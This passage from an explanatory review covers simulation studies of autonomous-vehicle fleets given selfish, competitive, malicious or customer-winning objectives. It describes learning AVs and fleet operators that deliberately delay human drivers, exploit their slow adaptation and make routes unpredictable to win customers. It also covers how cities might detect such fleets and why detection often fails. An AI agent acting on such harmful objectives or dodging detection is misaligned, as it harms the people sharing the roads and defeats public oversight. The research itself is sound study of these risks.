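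The people on B had expected about 16 minutes. After the bad day they expect between 18 and 19, so around 50 of them switch to A the next morning. The operator foresees this too and moves all 500 vehicles back to A, where the trip now takes about 18 minutes. The drivers who switched to avoid congestion are caught in it again, and the slow drift towards B starts over.

The operator can reroute the fleet overnight, so it needs to do so only when the humans have nearly adapted. In this example, human trips average about 16.5 minutes on the days when the fleet switches to B and about 17.3 minutes on the days when it returns to A, which is 9 to 15 percent longer than the 15.1 minutes before the fleet arrived. The fleet is also delayed, most of all on the days when its vehicles spend 28 minutes on B.

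By the same estimates, the switching starts at a share of about 45 percent. Below that, enough humans stay on A to keep the fleet there permanently, and traffic settles into a predictable state that is worse than before.

Jamróz and Kucharski compare this day-by-day method with plans that the operator fixes in advance. Suppose both routes take 5 minutes when empty and have a capacity of 500, and there are again 500 AVs and 500 humans who care only about time. If the fleet keeps to any fixed split, the humans adjust until both routes carry 500 vehicles, and everyone takes 10 minutes. If the operator instead tosses a coin to choose one route for the whole fleet, as in the example by Babaioff and colleagues, the humans average 11.25 minutes. Jamróz and Kucharski prove that on two routes the operator can achieve the most harmful plan fixed in advance by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities,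 between sending the whole fleet on one route and sending it all on the other.

An operator who waits to see which routes the humans choose can always pick the one with more of them. The humans' average travel time is then at least 11.25 minutes, and it rises to 13 when slow learning leaves 300 of them on the wrong route. Jamróz and Kucharski expect the waiting fleet to do more harm over many days than the best plan fixed in advance. They also suspect that operators would prefer waiting because it looks less chaotic than coin-tossing and would attract less attention.

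### Human tastes and heavier traffic

Jamróz and colleagues varied the spread of drivers' tastes and the amount of traffic only for the selfish fleet. When tastes differed widely, a small fleet gained a lot and humans tended to lose slightly. When tastes were nearly uniform, both groups gained and the humans gained most. In light traffic the fleet gained at the humans' expense, and in very heavy traffic it hardly mattered who belonged to the fleet.

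Applying these findings to malicious fleets would be a mistake. Drivers who cared only about time could avoid the harm by switching routes, as in the earlier example with 7,000 drivers. The formulas then give 16.4 minutes for everyone at any malicious share below roughly 48 percent. The harm done by small malicious fleets in this model therefore depends on people who keep taking a route because they like it. Above roughly 48 percent, though, drivers without route preferences might switch from one route to the other in greater numbers than the default commuters do.

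In heavy traffic, a selfish fleet has little to gain, but a malicious one may be more disruptive than in lighter traffic. With 2,000 drivers instead of 1,000, the human drivers divide almost evenly between the routes, so a much smaller fleet can upset the balance. The estimated share at which a malicious fleet starts to switch routes drops from about 45 percent to a little over 10 percent, though no simulation has tested that estimate.

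### Two routes, perfect foresight and learning from experience

An attack of this kind can do less harm on two separate routes than in the theoretical networks where one path crosses many others. Jamróz and colleagues argue that even dense street networks have bottlenecks, such as river crossings, that resemble their model. But the travel-time formula treats each day as a single block of traffic. It doesn't include queues that spill into other streets or let commuters avoid a jam by leaving earlier.

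The assumption of perfect foresight, which seems the least realistic, probably matters less for a malicious fleet than for a selfish one, which needs to find the right split. In the worked example, sending the whole fleet by A is the most harmful choice as long as more than about 418 of the 800 humans take A. The operator expects 600 and could be wrong by 180 without changing its choice. A larger fleet operates close to the point where the most harmful choice changes. Errors are more likely there, but they reduce the harm only slightly because both choices do nearly the same damage. Jamróz and Kucharski suggest that yesterday's traffic counts might serve as a forecast where people change their habits slowly.

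The human drivers, by contrast, have less information than real drivers, because they learn only from their own trips and have no navigation app or traffic news. Better information about past days would correct their outdated estimates sooner, but it could not remove all of the fleet's advantage. In the example with 500 AVs, the operator chooses after the humans, so it can hold their average at 16.5 minutes or more however they split between the routes. Only information about what the fleet will do that morning would change this.

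Live information may also have drawbacks. In the model in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020), widespread use of routing apps was enough to make congestion oscillate, as drivers kept switching between highways to save time. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled a population in which only some drivers follow an app, and proved that traffic always converges to a stable equilibrium. It is therefore unclear whether apps would protect people from a malicious fleet or give the fleet larger swings in congestion to exploit.

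The model also keeps the fleet's membership fixed. If drivers could join or leave, an operator that only wanted more customers might have reason to make the roads unpredictable for everyone else. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) and *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) both argue this.

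### Recognising and countering such a fleet

People choosing routes on their own can make traffic oscillate, so oscillation doesn't prove that a fleet is malicious. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (Qi et al., 2023) describes experiments at Tianjin University in which 312 students, in groups of 16 or 24, repeatedly chose between two or three routes and earned more if they chose well. The companion paper, *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023), reports that the number of students on each route kept rising and falling and never settled. In groups that small, two or three people switching routes make a visible difference, so the swings may be smaller among thousands of commuters. Even so, a city would need to know how much its traffic normally varies before blaming a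 fleet.

Jamróz and Kucharski offer a first step towards detection. They find that a city that knows the fleet's size and aim can work out how many vehicles on each route belong to it from the total counts, whenever the operator gives more weight to its own travel time than to that of the humans. This condition covers selfish, disruptive and malicious fleets. In the worked example, the city would count 800 vehicles on A and 200 on B. If a malicious fleet of 200 were on B, all the humans would have to be on A, and then the operator would have sent its vehicles to A as well. So the fleet must be on A, with 600 humans. The method fails for altruistic and social fleets, because different divisions between humans and AVs can lead to the same totals.

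However, the method requires the operator's aim and fleet size, which a malicious operator is unlikely to tell the city. It also gives only the number of fleet vehicles on each route. Jamróz and Kucharski leave the problem of identifying individual vehicles for later work.

Nobody has tested a countermeasure in the two-route simulation. Jamróz and colleagues say only that regulation may become necessary. Existing proposals address oscillations that arise without malice. Bianchin and Pasqualetti would regulate how quickly travellers react to congestion. In the model in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), drivers avoid jams caused by outdated information if they receive travel times averaged over a period, or if only some drivers receive travel times at all. Both remedies make drivers respond less sharply, which could make things worse against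 a malicious fleet, because the fleet exploits slow human reactions.

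## Learning vehicles told to delay human drivers: Csömör and Cologne

Akman and colleagues simulated traffic in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, on routes that cross one another at ordinary junctions. Without an operator or a forecast, each of 377 AVs has to learn by trial and error which routes delay the human drivers. At the two-route bottleneck, by contrast, an operator with a perfect forecast calculated the most harmful split every morning.

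### The town and its drivers

The simulation covers one rush hour with 1,200 drivers. Each makes a single trip from one of two origins to one of two destinations and chooses among three routes. On empty roads the routes take between 0.7 and 3.2 minutes. Most drivers leave near the middle of the hour, so queues build and then clear. SUMO simulates the vehicles' movement, and PARCOUR, a program that Akman and colleagues wrote for the experiment, runs the learning.

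The human drivers update their estimates after each trip just as the commuters at the bottleneck did. Their choices are partly random, and the probability of taking a route is proportional to

exp(β · estimated travel time)

where β is a negative number that differs from driver to driver, between −0.2 and −0.8. If times are in minutes, a driver at one end of this range takes a given route about 1.2 times as often as one that is a minute slower, and a driver at the other end about 2.2 times as often. Even experienced drivers therefore keep turning up on slow routes, which limits how well they can avoid trouble.

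The experiment lasts 6,000 simulated days. For the first 1,000, all drivers are human and their habits settle. Then 377 of them, or 31.4 percent, become AVs. For the next 3,000 days, the AVs learn while the other 823 drivers keep using the estimates they have already formed. This phase represents a company training its vehicles on a model of the city before releasing them. In the last 2,000 days, the humans learn again, and the two groups adapt to each other.

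Akman and colleagues ran the experiment with six objectives. The trips, departure times and the 377 people who switched to AVs were the same each time, so differences in results between the objectives do not come from differences in demand.

### Six objectives from one formula

At the end of each day, every AV receives a score that it tries to make as low as possible:

score = φ1 · (own time) + φ2 · (AV average) + φ3 · (human average) + φ4 · (average of all vehicles)

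The four weights define the objective, and negative weights again favour long trips.

| Objective | φ1: own time | φ2: AVs | φ3: humans | φ4: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The competitive AV is a disruptive agent. COeXISTENCE, the Kraków research project that produced this experiment, lists the same weights in the documentation for its newer simulator, RouteRL.

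The objectives differ less than they appear to in the table. Picking another route can change an AV's own travel time by a minute or more. The other three terms are averages over the many vehicles that depart within five minutes before or after the AV. These include about 140 human drivers on average, and more at the peak. An AV that delays them by five minutes in total raises their average travel time by about two seconds.

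A competitive AV is therefore almost selfish. With weights of 2 and −1, it will accept an extra minute of travel only if the human average rises by at least two minutes, or roughly 270 minutes of human delay in total. The disruptive operator at the bottleneck, whose weights applied to total travel times, would give up its own time for far less human delay. Collaborative and social AVs are also close to selfish, since half of their score is their own travel time and the other half hardly depends on any single AV. Only the altruistic and malicious AVs gain little or nothing by keeping their own trips short.

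### What an AV observes and how it learns

An AV chooses its route at departure using six numbers. Each of the three routes has one number for recent departures by other AVs and one for recent departures by humans. A vehicle that has just left adds 300 to the number for its route, one that left a minute ago adds 240, and one that left four minutes ago adds 60. After five minutes, a departure no longer counts.

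The numbers include only vehicles with the same origin and destination as the AV. They leave out trips between the other three pairs of places, although those trips use some of the same junctions, and they don't include speeds or queue lengths. A malicious AV can learn that a route usually delays people, but it can't directly tell whether a queue has formed there today.

Each AV has its own deep Q-network, a small neural network that turns the six numbers into an estimated score for each route. The AV usually takes the route with the best estimate. It then uses a memory of its last 256 days to adjust the network, reducing the squared error between estimated and actual scores. The AVs don't communicate or share what they have learned. In the terms of the earlier theory, they are malicious drivers without a common controller.

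To find out what each route does, an AV must sometimes choose at random. The probability of a random choice starts at 99 percent and is multiplied by 0.998 every day. An AV therefore makes almost 500 random choices during the 3,000 days in which the humans do not learn, but only about one in the 2,000 days after that, when the humans start to react.

### Who lost time

Each result is the change in average travel time from the last 100 days before the AVs arrived to the last 100 days of the experiment. A plus sign means longer trips.

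| Objective of the AVs | AV trips | Human trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Social | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Competitive | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Altruistic | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

Malicious AVs made human trips 5.43 percent longer, or about 10 seconds on a three-minute trip. Selfish AVs trained the same way lengthened them by 0.70 percent, so the malicious objective made the delay almost eight times as large. The competitive AVs did barely more harm than the selfish ones, as one would expect from their weights.

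The malicious AVs themselves lost far more than the humans. AVs made up 31.4 percent of the traffic and humans 68.6 percent, which gives the following contributions to the total:

0.314 × 36.29 + 0.686 × 5.43 ≈ 11.4 + 3.7 ≈ 15.1

The malicious vehicles therefore lost about three minutes for every minute the humans lost. This calculation assumes that both groups had similar trips beforehand, which seems to be true because the same weighting reproduces the published totals for all six objectives.

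Such losses would matter to a fleet that delays others to win customers, a motive that Jamróz and colleagues consider plausible. In Csömör the fleet would lose customers with this strategy, because human drivers lost much less time than AV passengers. Losing customers would not matter to an attacker who had taken over other people's vehicles.

### How the harm spreads through junctions

Akman and colleagues chart the route choices for one of the four pairs of start and end points, where the three routes take 2.1, 1.4 and 3.2 minutes on empty roads. Selfish AVs crowded onto the most favourable routes, and a few more humans than before took the slowest one. Malicious AVs spread more evenly over all three routes, and more AVs took the slowest route than under any other objective.

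Akman and colleagues attribute this to right of way. The three routes meet at several junctions, and traffic on the slowest route has priority at some of them, including the last one before the destination. A steady stream of AVs on that route can hold up the drivers on the other two.

Suppose a driver waiting at a side road needs a six-second gap to pull out. If a vehicle passes on the main road every ten seconds, one waiting driver can pull out after each vehicle, but if one passes every five seconds, nobody can. Doubling the traffic on the main road therefore blocks the side road completely, even though the main road may still flow freely. Real vehicles arrive at irregular intervals, so a few drivers would still find a gap, but the queue could grow quickly.

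At a priority junction, a vehicle can delay people on a route it never uses, so human drivers who avoid the streets where the AVs are may still have to wait for them at the next junction. This doesn't happen in the two-route model, where a vehicle delays only people on its own route. The same effect occurs on a larger scale in the theoretical networks where one path interferes with many others.

The explanation is plausible, but Akman and colleagues infer it from the map, the route choices and pictures of congestion. They do not report how long drivers waited on each approach. Repeating the experiment with the priority reversed would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the malicious AVs should then choose the slowest route less often.

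The harm was also uneven. People travelling between some pairs of places lost time, while others saw no difference or even arrived sooner. This would be expected if the damage occurs at particular junctions, since not everyone has to give way to the AVs. Where AVs moved off a route that humans liked, the remaining drivers may have benefited. Some people therefore lost more than the average of 5.43 percent, and a city that looked only at the average could miss these larger losses.

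Human trips became even longer after the human drivers began to learn again, whereas on two separate roads, drivers who react well can escape most of the harm. Akman and colleagues report the longer trips but do not establish their cause, and at least two explanations fit.

One possible explanation is that the human drivers added to their own delays. A driver who leaves a slow route adds traffic to another, and may join a queue at a junction where the new route has to give way. Each driver has good reason to switch, but together they can lengthen the queue.

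The other explanation is that the AVs became better at doing harm. In the last phase, more of them took the route that is fastest on empty roads. They made almost no random choices by then, so the change must have come from updated estimates, as the human drivers' new behaviour altered the scores for routes the AVs were already taking. Letting the humans adapt while keeping the AVs' policies fixed would separate the two explanations.

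### Malice or poor learning

The altruistic AVs were supposed to minimise everyone's travel time, but they made the average trip 7.06 percent longer and their own trips 23.06 percent longer. Selfish AVs shortened the average trip by 0.96 percent. Someone who knew only the AVs' travel times and the total for the town might have mistaken the altruistic AVs for malicious ones.

The likely cause is that an altruistic or malicious AV's choice is only weakly linked to its score. When a selfish AV picks a bad route, its score worsens at once because its own trip takes longer. An altruistic or malicious AV must detect a change of perhaps two seconds in an average that also depends on what hundreds of other vehicles do that day. In the malicious runs, the mean squared error of the AVs' estimates fell to about 1 early on and stayed near that level. If scores are in minutes, the estimates were typically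 wrong by about a minute.

It is unclear how much of the 5.43 percent is due to malice. AVs that had learned nothing and chose at random would also spread evenly over the three routes, and the Csömör experiment has no run with random choices for comparison. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of learning algorithms on real street networks, includes such a run. In the French town of St. Arnoult, 40 percent of the vehicles chose among four routes at random. Those vehicles took about 14 percent longer than drivers had before, and the remaining humans took about 3 percent longer. Random routing can thus cause a noticeable part of the harm seen in Csömör without any harmful objective.

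The same benchmark gives a reason to doubt the learning method. In it, AVs used independent deep Q-networks, as in Csömör, to try to shorten their own trips. After 6,000 days of training, their travel times in two of the three towns tested were within 1 percent of those from random choice. The selfish AVs in Csömör clearly did better, but they had the easiest objective to learn.

Poor learning can do more damage than the malicious AVs did in Csömör. In the 22-vehicle network described earlier, drivers on the shorter of two routes have to give way to those on the longer one. The selfish AVs there were only trying to arrive sooner, but when they failed to settle on a good solution, the average human trip rose from 53 seconds to between about 66 and 72, an increase of roughly a quarter to a third (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025).

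The altruistic AVs chose bad routes for themselves, as the malicious ones did, yet human trips became 0.27 percent shorter, so poor routing alone did not harm the humans in Csömör. The two groups of AVs had the same trips, the same learning method and a similarly weak signal, so the gap between −0.27 percent and the malicious AVs' +5.43 percent probably comes from the objective. The malicious AVs seem to have learned something about how to delay people, although nobody knows how close they came to causing the greatest possible harm.

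The numbers are rough. Akman and colleagues ran each experiment three times, at about 18 hours of computing time each, and give the main percentages as averages without a range. For trips from one of the two origins, the effect on human travel times varied widely between runs. The malicious result is so far from the selfish one that the direction of the difference is probably right, but the differences among the four objectives that include the AV's own time are too small to mean much. All the results come from one town with randomly assigned trips, and a different set of junctions could make the effect larger or smaller.

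### Cologne and the shared reward

The second experiment with malicious learners uses a small part of Cologne and only 100 drivers. Akman and colleagues ran it to demonstrate RouteRL. After 100 days of human learning, 40 of the drivers become AVs and train to make human trips as long as possible. The AVs then drive for another 100 days with fixed policies.

In Cologne, unlike in Csömör, all the AVs receive the same reward. The malicious objective was chosen partly for convenience. COeXISTENCE's *Medium-Sized Network*, a set of tutorials for the simulator, explains that malicious AVs share one reward, which makes them well suited to testing algorithms designed for teamwork.

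A shared reward creates a problem of its own. If human trips take longer today, each of the 40 AVs receives the same good score, including those that did nothing to cause the delay. The algorithms tested in Cologne deal with this in different ways:

- Value decomposition networks (VDN) give each AV its own estimate of how good each route is, and train the estimates so that their sum predicts the shared reward.
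- QMIX combines the individual estimates with an additional neural network, which allows more complicated combinations than a sum. The combined estimate can never fall when one AV's estimate rises, so the best choice for each AV is also the best for the group.
- Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) trains each AV's policy directly, with the help of a "critic", a network that has information about the whole system during training and judges how well things are going.

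Suppose two AVs can each take route A or route B, and the humans lose 6 minutes if both take A but nothing otherwise. No sum of separate estimates for the two AVs matches these losses exactly. If all four combinations are equally common, the best fit predicts a loss of 4.5 minutes when both AVs take A, 1.5 when only one does, and −1.5 when neither does. These predictions are wrong, but each AV still learns correctly that A is the more harmful route. Congestion often works like this, with little delay until enough vehicles arrive together, so a sum may be a good enough guide.

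VDN earned the highest rewards in Cologne, but it may not be the best method for malicious fleets elsewhere, because the ranking of algorithms changes from one network to another. In the URB benchmark by Akman and colleagues, which did not include VDN, QMIX did best of four algorithms in two towns and worse than random choice in the third. The AVs in that benchmark had ordinary objectives, and nobody has published a similar comparison for malicious ones.

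Human trips also became longer in Cologne, but the malicious AVs there arrived sooner than the humans, whereas those in Csömör lost far more time than the people they were delaying. Akman and colleagues chart the travel times from a QMIX run but do not discuss the difference. Better training alone cannot explain the difference, because the AVs' own travel time was not part of the reward in either town. The following explanations are untested inferences.

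The most harmful route in Cologne may also be a fast one, as it was for small malicious fleets at the bottleneck. The AVs would then arrive early as a side effect. In Csömör, however, some of the most harmful positions seem to be on a slow route with priority.

The junctions may also differ. RouteRL takes its Cologne network from a benchmark for controlling traffic lights. At a priority junction, a stream of vehicles can keep vehicles on a side road from entering. Traffic lights prevent this by giving each road a turn, so a malicious AV would have less reason to take a long detour.

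The Csömör results compare each group with itself before the AVs arrived, whereas the Cologne result compares AVs with humans. The Cologne groups are small, with 40 vehicles in one and 60 in the other, so the AVs may have had shorter trips to begin with.

Finally, the AVs' lead may have little to do with malice. In a larger RouteRL experiment in Manhattan, AVs arrived before the humans under every objective that Akman and colleagues tested, although their lead shrank when their share rose from 12.5 to 20 percent. The lead's presence under every objective suggests that the simulated humans are slow for another reason, perhaps because their behavioural model keeps sending some of them down poor routes.

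RouteRL includes the Csömör network, so researchers could narrow down the cause by training malicious AVs there with a shared reward and VDN. If the AVs still lost a third of their time, the cause would probably be the town rather than the learning method.

### Later work and the problem of detection

The same group continued to study learning AVs in 2026, but with other objectives. Psarou, Akman and colleagues report in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* that AVs often fail to find the best solution, or need very long training, in both simple and complex networks. Psarou and colleagues train selfish and socially aware AVs. They measure each socially aware AV's marginal cost, which takes one extra simulation per day, and include it in that AV's reward. This gives the socially aware AVs a much clearer signal than the altruistic AVs had in Csömör.

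This removes most of the noise that made learning hard in Csömör, but it takes a lot of computing time. Training 400 AVs for 10,000 days requires four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduce that number by doing the calculation only for the AVs whose choices matter most. The method was designed to limit harm, but an accurate measure of how much each vehicle delays others would presumably be just as useful to a malicious learner. The Csömör figures may therefore understate the harm that better-trained malicious AVs could do.

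Akman and colleagues leave open whether anyone could detect malicious AVs. A single malicious AV in Csömör would not stand out, because it takes one of three ordinary routes and obeys the rules at every junction. Slow AV trips and a slower network don't prove malice either, since altruistic AVs also produce both. A city would at least need separate travel times for human drivers, broken down by origin and destination, because the harm varies so much between trips.

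The counting method by Jamróz and Kucharski, which recovers a fleet's routes from total traffic, does extend to networks with crossing routes and several origins. It requires a condition on how traffic on one road affects delays on another, however, and priority junctions can violate it. For a main road and a side road that gives way to it, the condition becomes

4ab > g²

Here a is the extra delay that one more vehicle on the main road causes on that road, b is the same quantity for the side road, and g is the extra delay that one more vehicle on the main road causes on the side road. When the main road flows freely and the side road has a long queue, a is close to zero and g is large, so the condition fails and the same counts may fit several different fleets.

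The method also assumes that the fleet finds the best routes for its objective every day. Vehicles that learn separately and make mistakes do not meet this assumption. Jamróz and Kucharski leave fleets that learn their routes and fleets with partly random choices to future research.

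## Fleets that harm others without aiming to

Malicious AVs in Csömör made human trips 5.43 percent longer, but selfish AVs, which were only trying to arrive sooner, made them 0.70 percent longer too. Anyone who suspects a fleet of malice has to subtract the delay that self-interest alone would have caused. That delay varies from place to place, and in a larger network it was more than twice as large as in Csömör.

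### Selfish vehicles in Ingolstadt and Provins

Psarou and colleagues simulated the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 drivers, and Provins in France, with 523. The trips vary much more than in Csömör. Ingolstadt has 306 pairs of origin and destination, and nearly every driver in Provins has a different pair. Each driver chooses among four routes.

For the first 300 days, all drivers are human and learn from experience. Some of them then become AVs, which train for 10,000 days and drive for another 100 with fixed policies. Each AV learns separately with REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of choices that led to high rewards. Before leaving, each AV receives an estimate of every route's travel time, taken from vehicles that set out earlier on the same trip.

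With 40 percent selfish AVs in Ingolstadt, human trips took 1.66 percent longer than before and AV trips took 3.74 percent less time. Average travel time across all vehicles fell by 0.5 percent, so a city that looked only at total travel time would record an improvement. In total, the AVs gained about a minute and a half for every minute the humans lost. Humans lost time in both Ingolstadt and Provins at every share of AVs that Psarou and colleagues tried.

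The simulated humans stop learning on day 300 and keep choosing routes with the same probabilities. Real drivers would start to avoid the routes that had become slower, which could make the true loss smaller, or larger if they ran into new queues.

Psarou and colleagues then added the AV's marginal cost, the extra travel time it imposes on everyone else, to its reward:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost)

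β sets how much weight the AV gives to other people's travel time. At β = 0.1, it will accept one extra minute if that saves other people more than ten minutes in total. With this reward, the humans' loss in Ingolstadt fell from 1.66 to 1.06 percent, and the average trip was 0.88 percent shorter than before the AVs arrived.

The AVs' own gain rose from 3.74 to 3.79 percent. Psarou and colleagues conclude that AVs benefit from being considerate. This is possible, since many of the vehicles an AV delays are other AVs. But the AVs' results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between the three runs, so a rise of 0.05 points is weak evidence for it. The improvement for humans is about three times as large as the variation between runs. The social reward therefore seems to have helped the humans without visibly reducing the AVs' gain.

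Larger weights worked less well. At β = 0.2, the humans gained another 0.1 percentage points, but the AVs lost 1.3 points of their advantage and the overall improvement shrank by 0.5 points. At β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and β = 1 in Provins, the humans did better still, but the AVs and the network as a whole did worse.

This result is unexpected from the formula alone. At β = 1, an AV's own time plus its marginal cost equals the total travel time of all vehicles minus what the total would have been without that AV. The total without the AV doesn't depend on its route, so an AV that learned perfectly would always pick the route that minimizes total travel time. The AVs probably don't learn this well because marginal cost adds up small changes in a thousand other trips, and those changes depend heavily on what the other AVs do that day. A larger β gives this noisy sum more weight in the reward.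 The altruistic AVs in Csömör seem to have failed for a similar reason.

### The marginal cost matrix

The calculation of marginal cost also produces a record of who delays whom. It takes four steps:

1. Simulate the day with every vehicle and note all the travel times.
2. Remove one AV. The other vehicles keep their routes and departure times, and the simulator reuses the same random numbers.
3. Simulate the day again. For each remaining vehicle, subtract the new travel time from the old one. The result is the delay that the missing AV had caused it.
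4. Put the AV back and repeat the process with the next one.

The results fill a table with one column for each AV removed, which is the marginal cost matrix. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, print part of a real one. It comes from the network with 22 vehicles and two routes, where drivers on the short route have to give way to those on the long one. AV 3 has taken the short route, and AVs 1 and 5 the long one. The delays are in seconds, with harm as a positive number:

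| | Caused by AV 1 | Caused by AV 3 | Caused by AV 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to AV 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Delay to AV 3 | 21 | – | 9.6 |
| Delay to AV 5 | 0 | 1.2 | – |
| Total caused | 21 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

Without AV 1, AV 3 would have arrived 21 seconds sooner. AV 5 sets out after AV 3 but still delays it by 9.6 seconds, because AV 3 has to wait for it at the junction. Counting only the delays caused by vehicles in front would leave out those 9.6 seconds.

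Each column sums to an AV's marginal cost, counting only these three vehicles. At β = 0.1, the 21 seconds of delay that AV 1 causes reduce its reward as much as 2.1 seconds of its own travel would. It would therefore move to the short route if that lengthened its trip by less than 2.1 seconds and delayed nobody there. At β = 1, the limit would be 21 seconds. The rows can't be summed this way because each entry assumes that only one vehicle is missing. Removing AVs 1 and 5 together might save AV 3 more or less than 30.6 seconds.

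The matrix measures effects and contains no information about motives. AV 1 has the highest total because its route has priority, and a human driver in its place would have caused the same delay.

In the 2025 experiments, Psarou and colleagues compressed each entry before adding them up, so that no delay could count for more than 1. With times in seconds, the delays of 21 and 9.6 both count as about 1, and the delay of 1.2 counts as 0.83. An AV's score therefore depends mostly on how many vehicles it delays and hardly on how long they wait. The Ingolstadt experiments used the plain sum.

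In the 22-vehicle network, AVs trained with this reward came close to the best solution after about 100 days with two of the three algorithms tested. After training, human trips averaged 51 or 52 seconds, compared with 64 to 70 when the AVs were selfish. But this network is an easy case, because the route that is best for each AV is also best for everybody else. In St. Arnoult, where an AV's best route can be worse for others, ten AVs among 111 drivers trained for 300 days. Total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, which is less than the variation between runs.

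### Millions of extra simulations

Calculating marginal cost for all 414 AVs in Ingolstadt took 4.14 million extra simulations, one for each AV on each day of training.

Psarou and colleagues also tested the more limited version, which applies only to the AVs whose choices matter most and leaves the others selfish. To find these AVs, they simulated 800,000 days with widely varying route choices. For each AV, they averaged the total travel time of all vehicles over the days on which it took its first route, then did the same for its second, third and fourth. An AV's choice matters if the four averages differ a lot.

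The table shows the results for Ingolstadt at β = 0.1. A plus sign means trips took longer than before the AVs arrived. The simulation counts include the 800,000 used for ranking.

| AVs with marginal cost in their reward | Extra simulations | Human trips | AV trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all selfish) | 0 | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| All | 4.14 million | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
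| Top 50% | 2.87 million | +1.17% | −3.78% | −0.81% |
| Top 40% | 2.46 million | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| Top 10% | 1.22 million | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |
| Random 10% | 0.42 million | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% |

Including the top 40 percent keeps about two thirds of the benefit to humans and takes about 40 percent fewer simulations. The ranking itself may not be worth the effort, because the top tenth did better than a random tenth by only 0.1 percentage points, which is again within the variation between runs.

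When only the top tenth of AVs were considerate, their trips became 0.18 percent longer, while those of the selfish AVs became 4.21 percent shorter. Some of this gap may come from the kind of trips the ranking picks out, since trips became 3.45 percent shorter for a randomly chosen tenth with the same reward. But in every mixed group the considerate AVs did worse than the selfish ones, so their owners would have a reason to switch the social reward off. Economists have long proposed to solve this incentive problem with a toll equal to each driver's marginal cost.

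### From social to malicious on one scale

Psarou and colleagues trained AVs only with β at zero or above, but the formula also allows negative values. An AV with a negative β earns a higher reward when it delays other people. With negative values included, most of the objectives in the earlier experiments fit on a single scale. This arrangement is an interpretation not found in the papers, although Psarou and colleagues label negative values "malicious behavior" in one chart.

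| β | The agent accepts one extra minute of its own travel if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | others save more than 1 minute in total | An AV that minimises everyone's total time |
| 0.1 | others save more than 10 minutes | The considerate AVs in Ingolstadt |
| 0 | never | Selfish AVs |
| About −0.004 | others lose more than about 270 minutes | The competitive AVs in Csömör |
| −9 | others lose more than about 7 seconds | The disruptive operator at the bottleneck |
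| No own-time term | others lose any time at all | Malicious AVs |

The positions of the competitive and disruptive agents are approximate because their objectives include only delays to humans, while marginal cost includes delays to everyone.

A negative β alone produces a disruptive agent. Pure malice requires removing the agent's own travel time from the formula altogether.

The chart with the "malicious" label shows how many stable outcomes the 22-vehicle network has at different values of β. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' route choices. At zero and at the positive values they tested, only one combination was stable, with every AV on the short route. At negative values, more than one could be stable. Agents trained to cause delay might therefore settle into different patterns from one training run to the next, which would make their effect harder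 to predict.

### Unpredictable routes as a way to win customers

A fleet operator may care more about its number of customers than about travel time. In the market-share model by Jamróz and colleagues, people decide every day whether to drive themselves or let the operator choose their route, and the operator wants as many customers as possible.

Their main example has two identical routes. With travel times scaled to minutes, each route takes 10 minutes when empty and 20 if all the traffic uses it. Ninety percent of people like riding in an AV, and a minute in one bothers them as much as 0.7 minutes of driving. The other 10 percent dislike it, and a minute in an AV bothers them as much as 1.3 minutes of driving.

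If the operator sticks to a fixed plan, the reluctant 10 percent never join, because they can always drive the faster route themselves and avoid the AV. So the operator tosses a coin every morning to decide which of the two routes gets 90 percent of the vehicles and which gets 10 percent. The reluctant customers always get the quieter route, where the trip takes 11 minutes but feels like 14.3 to them. The rest get the crowded route, where the trip takes 19 minutes but feels like 13.3. Anyone driving outside the fleet has to guess which route is faster and averages 15 minutes, so everyone stays with the fleet.

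The average trip now takes 18.2 minutes. With an even split it would take 15, so the plan that wins every customer makes the average trip 21 percent longer.

Jamróz and colleagues also describe how a fleet could get to this point. The fleet starts by copying the routes that people already take, and the 90 percent who like AVs join. The operator then sends all these vehicles down one route, chosen by coin toss. People who still drive themselves used to spend 15 minutes on the trip every day, and now spend either 10.5 or 19.5. Finally, the operator promises them a trip of at most 11 minutes, and they join too.

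In the middle of this process, uncertainty about travel times harms the independent drivers. Their average is still 15 minutes, so a study of average travel times would not detect the harm. Suppose that arriving a minute late is twice as bad as arriving a minute early. A driver who faces 11 or 19 minutes with equal probability then does best to leave 19 minutes ahead every day and arrive 8 minutes early half the time. In this example, allowing for the worst case is the better choice once the chance of a jam exceeds one in three. Ordinary accidents and roadworks rarely make a route that unreliable.

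It is debatable whether this fleet harms others "without aiming to". Its objective doesn't include other people's delay, but its plan works only because independent drivers can't tell which route will be clear. The harm is a means of winning customers, so unlike a malicious fleet, this one would presumably stop causing it if it found an easier way to win them.

The example has not been tested in a traffic simulation. It assumes that the fleet has no competitors and that independent drivers have no information about the day's traffic. If an app showed these drivers each morning which route the fleet was about to fill, they would travel the other route in 11 minutes, and the reluctant customers would leave the fleet. Jamróz and colleagues urge policymakers to consider regulating such a market.

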